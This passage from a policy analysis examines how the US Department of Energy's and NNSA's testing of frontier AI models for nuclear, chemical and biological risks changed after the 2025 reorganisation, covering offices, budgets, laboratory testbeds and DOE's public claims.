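A recent law may also limit what NNSA can test. According to CustomsMobile's unofficial copy of the US Code, NNSA may spend its AI research and development money from fiscal year 2026 onwards only on its nuclear security missions. Testing a model for nuclear risk should qualify. To test whether a model helps with nerve agents or viruses, NNSA might have to show a connection to nuclear security or pay with money the law doesn't restrict.

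### The office behind FASST

In his 2023 order, Biden directed DOE to create an office to "coordinate development of AI and other critical and emerging technologies" across the department and its laboratories. DOE opened the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies that December (Department of Energy, *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies*, 2024). The office led FASST, and DOE published its page on the initiative under the office's name (Department of Energy, 2024).

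The office was tiny for one leading a proposal worth billions. It had no budget line of its own in fiscal years 2024 and 2025, so other parts of the Department of Energy (DOE) presumably paid for its staff. DOE's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification Volume 2* (2025) requested $2 million and six employees, who would have coordinated work across 12 other offices and all 17 laboratories. By then Trump had revoked the order that created the office, but DOE still wanted to give it permanent funding. In the request, DOE described the office's work as supporting American leadership in technology, informing policy and forming partnerships with industry, and did not mention testing models for risk.

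The office disappeared from DOE's organisation chart when the department reorganised in November 2025. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) and the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that it had become the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps. FedScoop suggested that some of its functions may have gone to the new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, and Latitude Media wrote in *The Department of Energy is reorganizing* that several of the new offices seemed to build on the old office's work.

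These accounts are compatible if DOE renamed the office and moved its responsibility for AI elsewhere. Holland & Knight says the AI and quantum office leads and coordinates the department's development of supercomputers and AI. Both offices report to Darío Gil, who also directs the Genesis Mission. It is unclear where the old office's staff went. Wu and Smith (2026) describe a major loss of staff across DOE in 2025, so some may have left the department.

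The change probably had little effect on testing models for nuclear risks, which was NNSA's job. The American Nuclear Society's *The DOE reorganization's impact on nuclear* found that NNSA was among the parts of the department that changed least and that none of its offices had closed. Losing a central coordinator could matter more for testing for chemical and biological risks, because the relevant experts work at both weapons and science laboratories, which report to different under secretaries.

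### What the laboratories released

The agenda appears to have changed more in the laboratories' public work than in the budget. The table lists only prominent examples from each year.

| Year | Tests for weapons risk | Tests of reliability and security | Building and using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | NNSA begins testing Claude; Los Alamos and OpenAI announce their study of novices | Argonne develops its tests of AI research assistants | DOE proposes FASST |
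| 2025 | NNSA and Anthropic announce the nuclear classifier; Argonne describes CHEMRISK; Los Alamos publishes its study | Idaho launches TAIGR | Los Alamos runs OpenAI's o3 on Venado; DOE makes the first Genesis awards |
| 2026 | CAISI's new agreements allow laboratory staff to join its tests | Oak Ridge introduces Photon; Livermore and DOE open Mjölnir and Stormbreaker | DOE demonstrates the Genesis platform and selects almost 300 projects; NNSA announces Aires Tide |

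In these examples, the newest public tests mostly check whether AI is reliable and hard to attack, which a department needs to know before it uses AI on a large scale. Earlier tests more often checked whether a stranger could use a model to make a weapon. Stormbreaker has elements of both.

The 2026 row is hard to interpret because tests can take months to become public, while a new Genesis award is announced in a press release the same day. Los Alamos published its results 17 months after announcing its study, and NNSA had been testing Claude for seven months before Anthropic disclosed it. A weapons-risk test that began in early 2026 might not become public until 2027, if at all.

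NNSA's own announcements changed in a similar way. Defense Daily's *NNSA Teams Up With AI Company on Tool* describes the classifier, and its *NNSA Requests Information On AI capabilities In National Security*, published a few months later, describes the agency's search for AI to use in its own operations. The second effort did not necessarily replace the first, because the specialists who assess nuclear threats may not be the people who buy software for weapons designers.

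### What DOE says about its testing

A Department of Energy web page on AI and national security, online in March 2026, still described the department as leading the government's "safety testing and systematic evaluations" of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, through NNSA. For chemical and biological threats, the department claimed only to coordinate assessments across the government. The date 3 June 2025 appears at the bottom of the page but may belong to a list of blog posts.

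DOE's general page on AI also kept its claims about testing. The May 2026 version of *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) opened by calling the Genesis Mission "a defining moment in American history". Further down, the department claimed to be "leading the way" in adversarial testing of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for cyber threats to the grid. By 20 November 2026, the page was titled *What is Super Intelligence?* but still made these claims about testing.

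These passages are weak evidence that testing continued, although DOE would probably have deleted them if it had openly abandoned testing. DOE seems to have changed little in them except the terminology, which an editor could have done without asking whether anyone was still running the tests. One heading in the November version still reads "AI testbeds", above a sentence about "SI testbeds". DOE also kept a line linking its testing to a strategy set out in executive orders and national security memoranda, though Trump had by then revoked the ones that told DOE to test models for weapons risks.

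The 2026 testbeds are better evidence because outsiders can ask to use them. They show that DOE was still investing in some kinds of AI testing under Trump, but not how often its experts test whether frontier models could help with weapons.

### Which claim fits best

For nuclear risk, the evidence best supports the claim that model testing continued while model building grew much faster. The responsible subprogramme kept its budget, NNSA asked for more funding, and the reorganisation left its offices in place. Over the same period, model building received new appropriations, a new office and a presidential programme.

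Even with a flat budget, testing may have shrunk relative to the need for it. In 2024 NNSA's known work was with one developer, but by May 2026 CAISI had testing agreements with five. If the same NNSA staff had to examine models from all five, each developer's models would get a fifth of the attention that Claude received, unless automated tests made up the difference. NNSA may also have lost its best-documented partner because of the dispute with Anthropic.

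The claim that testing moved into secrecy doesn't fit nuclear work well, because NNSA was already testing Claude in a top secret environment in 2024. It is more plausible for chemical and biological work, where DOE can run classified tests under its agreement with Commerce. But the public record would look the same if the tests had been cancelled, so it can't show on its own that they became secret.

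Other agencies, including Commerce with its chemistry questions, have also taken on more testing. But DOE had never led classified cyber tests of frontier models, so when Trump assigned those tests to other agencies, he expanded their testing more than he took testing away from DOE.

Critics of the reorganisation have mostly had other concerns. The Federation of American Scientists' *New DOE Re-Organization Raises Uncertainty for American Science, Energy Innovation, and Affordability* described "a clear shift in priorities" and counted eight dismantled offices, but its complaint was about clean energy and efficiency. It listed the AI and quantum office among the new divisions DOE had elevated, which supports the view that building AI gained status within the department.

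The case that DOE's testing shrank is strongest for chemical and biological risks. The roadmap and pilot project that Biden ordered have no published successor, the office that coordinated AI across the department has lost its name and perhaps its role, and the new limit on NNSA's AI money may make such tests harder to fund. None of this proves that the laboratories do less chemical and biological testing than in 2024, but no budget request comparable to NNSA's shows that they have maintained it.
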